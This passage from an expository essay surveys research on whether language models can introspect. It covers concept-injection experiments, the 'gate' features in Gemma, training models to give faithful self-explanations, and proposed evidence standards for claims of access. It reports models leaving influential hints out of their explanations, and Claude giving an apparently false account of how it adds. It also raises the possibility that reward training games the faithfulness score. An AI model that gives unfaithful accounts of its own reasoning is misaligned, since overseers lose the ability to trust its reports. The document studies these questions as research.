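Models normally deny having injected thoughts, so anything that turns a "no" into a "yes" would look like detection. Godet raised this objection in 2025 after testing Mistral-22B. Injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, but it had about the same effect on questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3.

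Lindsey had tried this control on Opus 4.1, using unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and injection did not produce more "yes" answers. The objection therefore seems stronger for some models than for others. A bias towards "yes" also wouldn't explain how a model names the injected concept. But injecting "bread" might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and it might say that it detects a thought because this gives it a chance to do so. Lindsey tested this by inviting Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing. The model still reported injected thoughts in 18% of 50 trials. Godet later found that Mistral-22B could also detect injections better than chance in a task without a yes-or-no answer.

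In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They found "gate" features that make the model answer "no" by default. Other features, which they call evidence carriers, respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, each responding to certain kinds of disturbance, so no small group of them is essential.

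Macar and colleagues confirmed the role of the gates by activation patching. When they reset the gates during an injection to their values from a run without one, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected run into an ordinary run, the model falsely reported a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Changing the features that most strongly promote "yes" had almost no effect.

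They also tested whether the vectors simply point in a direction that means "yes". If so, a vector that triggers detection should stop doing so when reversed. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection. A general bias towards "yes" may contribute to the effect, but it can't explain these pairs.

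Gemma acquires its ability to distinguish an injected thought from none after its initial training on text. Before any further training, it claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared only after developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Later training may also hide some of what a model can detect. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies its refusals. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar effect in an experiment that injected concepts into earlier text and ended the injections before asking about them. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% otherwise. With a prompt that explained how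 a model might access its earlier states, sensitivity to injections rose to 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion therefore applies here too, because a model that reports noticing nothing may report more when asked a better question.

### What the model detects

In Lindsey's experiment, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding trials in which the prompt, rather than a direct change to its activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. They seem to have detected that something was unusual without identifying what kind of thing it was. The gates in Gemma fit this interpretation, because disturbances in many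 directions can suppress them.

Singh and colleagues argue that true introspection requires a model to have a representation about its other representations, such as "my normal state has changed", and not just to respond reliably. They contrast this with a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The program could be accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

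This distinction affects what to call the ability more than whether its reports are true. A smoke alarm's ringing is good evidence of smoke even though the alarm isn't aware of detecting it. The trials with misleading prompts cast more doubt on the reports, because in those trials the models reported an injected thought when nobody had injected one.

Models also report some concepts more reliably than others. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In Gemma, vectors that scored higher on the direction separating detected from undetected concepts also tended to promote the concept's name more strongly as the next word (correlation 0.605). Naming a concept relied mostly on different, later layers from those used to detect it.

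If a model can only report representations that are close to a word, Claude is unlikely to be able to report the features behind its sum. English has words for "bread" and "carry", but none for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This is speculative, since the injected vectors mostly stood for single words, not steps in a calculation.

### Training a model to explain itself

Training that rewards accurate explanations might supply the link that Claude's training lacked. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two open 8-billion-parameter models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. For example, they asked the models why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but change its answer to wanting to take credit if the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed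 late.

The explanation should then mention "secretly" if and only if adding the word changed the answer. During training, the model received a reward of 1 when its explanation met this standard and 0 otherwise.

To measure success, Cheah and colleagues used the correlation between a word's influence and its mention in the explanation. Suppose that an added word changes the answer to 50 questions out of 100. The model mentions the word in 40 of those 50 cases, and in 10 of the 50 where the word made no difference. The correlation is then

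(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6

A model gets no credit for mentioning every added word or none of them. The hint test lacks this safeguard because it includes only cases in which the hint had an effect.

Scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of question used in training, and 0.691 on a set that the models had not trained on. Cheah and colleagues also trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer. These predictions reached a correlation of over 0.66 with the word's real influence, but the models still struggled to mention the same words when explaining their answers.

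The higher scores could mean that the models gained access to what had influenced them, or that they learned a better theory of which words tend to matter. Most readers would guess that "secretly" changes the impression Jordan makes, so a model could learn to mention such words without using any information about how it reached its own answer.

Training Llama 3.1 8B on neutral words inserted at random helped it somewhat with phrases that expressed the user's opinion, but training on those phrases did not help it with random words. Qwen3 8B showed no transfer in either direction. This limited transfer favours the second explanation, because a theory about one kind of insertion would probably fail on another. However, a model could also learn to consult its own processing for only one kind of cause.

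A more informative test would include an observer control, a second model trained on the record of which words had changed the first model's answers. If the second model predicted new cases as well as the first, we would not need to suppose that the first had special access to its own processing. Explanations based on an accurate theory of the model's behaviour would still be useful to readers, but they would be least reliable in unusual cases, where readers most need them.

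Training might also raise the score by changing the answers. The method calculates each word's influence from the current model's behaviour, so the reward would rise if the model stopped responding to words it was unlikely to mention. Similarly, the cook could make her recipe true by starting to measure her salt. Her guests would then have an accurate account, but she would not understand any better how she used to cook.

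### What would count as evidence of access

In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh proposed a standard of evidence for claims about whether a model can report how it reached an answer. The experiments behind it used questions that began with a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but only 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations gave the expert as a reason.

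An omission can arise in two ways. The process that writes the explanation may make no use of the expert's opinion, or it may use the opinion without mentioning it. To distinguish these, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed, changed which option the expert had named, and looked for effects inside the network while it explained the answer. Each kind of evidence needs its own control:

| Apparent evidence that the explanation uses the cause | What else could produce it | Control |
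|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cause's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for writing any fluent text | Other components of the same kind, equally important in general |
| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cause |
| A direction in the activations predicts the cause, and editing it changes the explanation | The information is present but unused, and any similar edit would have an effect | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

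Copying activations from the answering run shifted the explanation by 0.194 on Eftekharizadeh's scale. In the second control, activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the expert had named, so the 0.194 shift is weak evidence of access.

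None of the three main models passed the tests. A fourth, smaller model passed on one measure, but this might be because the real edit was larger than the controls, about three times as large as one and twelve times as large as the other. Under this standard, passing is necessary to establish access but does not prove it. Failing means only that access is "not established", because the explanation might use the cause by a route that nobody tested.

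By this standard, Lindsey's team has good evidence about how Claude reached 95 when adding 36 and 59, since changing the features on the last-digit path changed the answer. Claude's statement about carrying therefore appears to be false. The team did not report a similar test of the process that wrote the statement, so claims about that process lack the same support.

Finding that the features that produced an answer are also active during the explanation would not be enough to show that the explanation reports how Claude reached the answer. To write that 6 + 9 is 15, Claude has to add 6 and 9 again, so the feature for that pair of digits would probably be active anyway. Suppressing that feature might disrupt the explanation, but only because the explanation contains a sum.

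A better test would vary the method and keep the question and answer the same. Researchers would need one run in which Claude reaches 95 by the two paths and another in which it carries, perhaps after special training, and they would have to confirm both methods by tracing. They could then copy activations from each run into the same explaining run and check whether the explanation changes from carrying to estimating when the activations come from the run that estimated. Such a change would be good evidence that Claude's explanation draws on how it added, provided that activations from a different sum done by the same method had the same effect and equally large edits unrelated to the method did not.

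If Claude described carrying every time, we could conclude only that its access to its method of adding is not established. Lindsey and colleagues make the stronger claim that Claude lacks "metacognitive" insight into how it adds. That may well be true, but a single false reply to a loosely worded question is weak evidence.
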